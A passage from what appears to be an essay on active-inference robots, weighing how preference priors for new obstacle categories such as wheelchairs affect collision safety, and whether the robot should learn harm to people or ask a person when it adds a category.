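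If the rule assigns wheelchairs a probability of zero, the resulting infinite scores may keep the robot out of a hospital ward altogether. If it assigns them a quarter and scales down the other three categories, the robot would rather hit a wheelchair than a table. If it splits furniture's share between furniture and wheelchairs, hitting a wheelchair is still about 500 times more acceptable than hitting a person. Giving wheelchairs the same probability as people would be much safer, but the rule would have to account for the fact that a wheelchair usually has someone in it.

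Da Costa and colleagues' proposal has an advantage here. An agent with a built-in preference about harm to people needs no separate preference about wheelchairs, as long as its model connects a collision with harm to the person in the wheelchair. The agent would start with flat preferences over everything else and learn which ones serve people's well-being. But unless somebody taught it the connection first, the robot might have to hit someone to learn it. In Wen's system, which creates new agents when errors persist, the first decision about a new category might not involve a person.

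The safest simple rule is for the robot to slow down and ask a person whenever it adds a category. But this could become tiresome if it added categories as readily as the game-playing agent AXIOM adds components, because it might ask about shadows, trolleys and wet floors all day. The robot would also have no name for the new category, so the person would first have to work out from the images what it was asking about.
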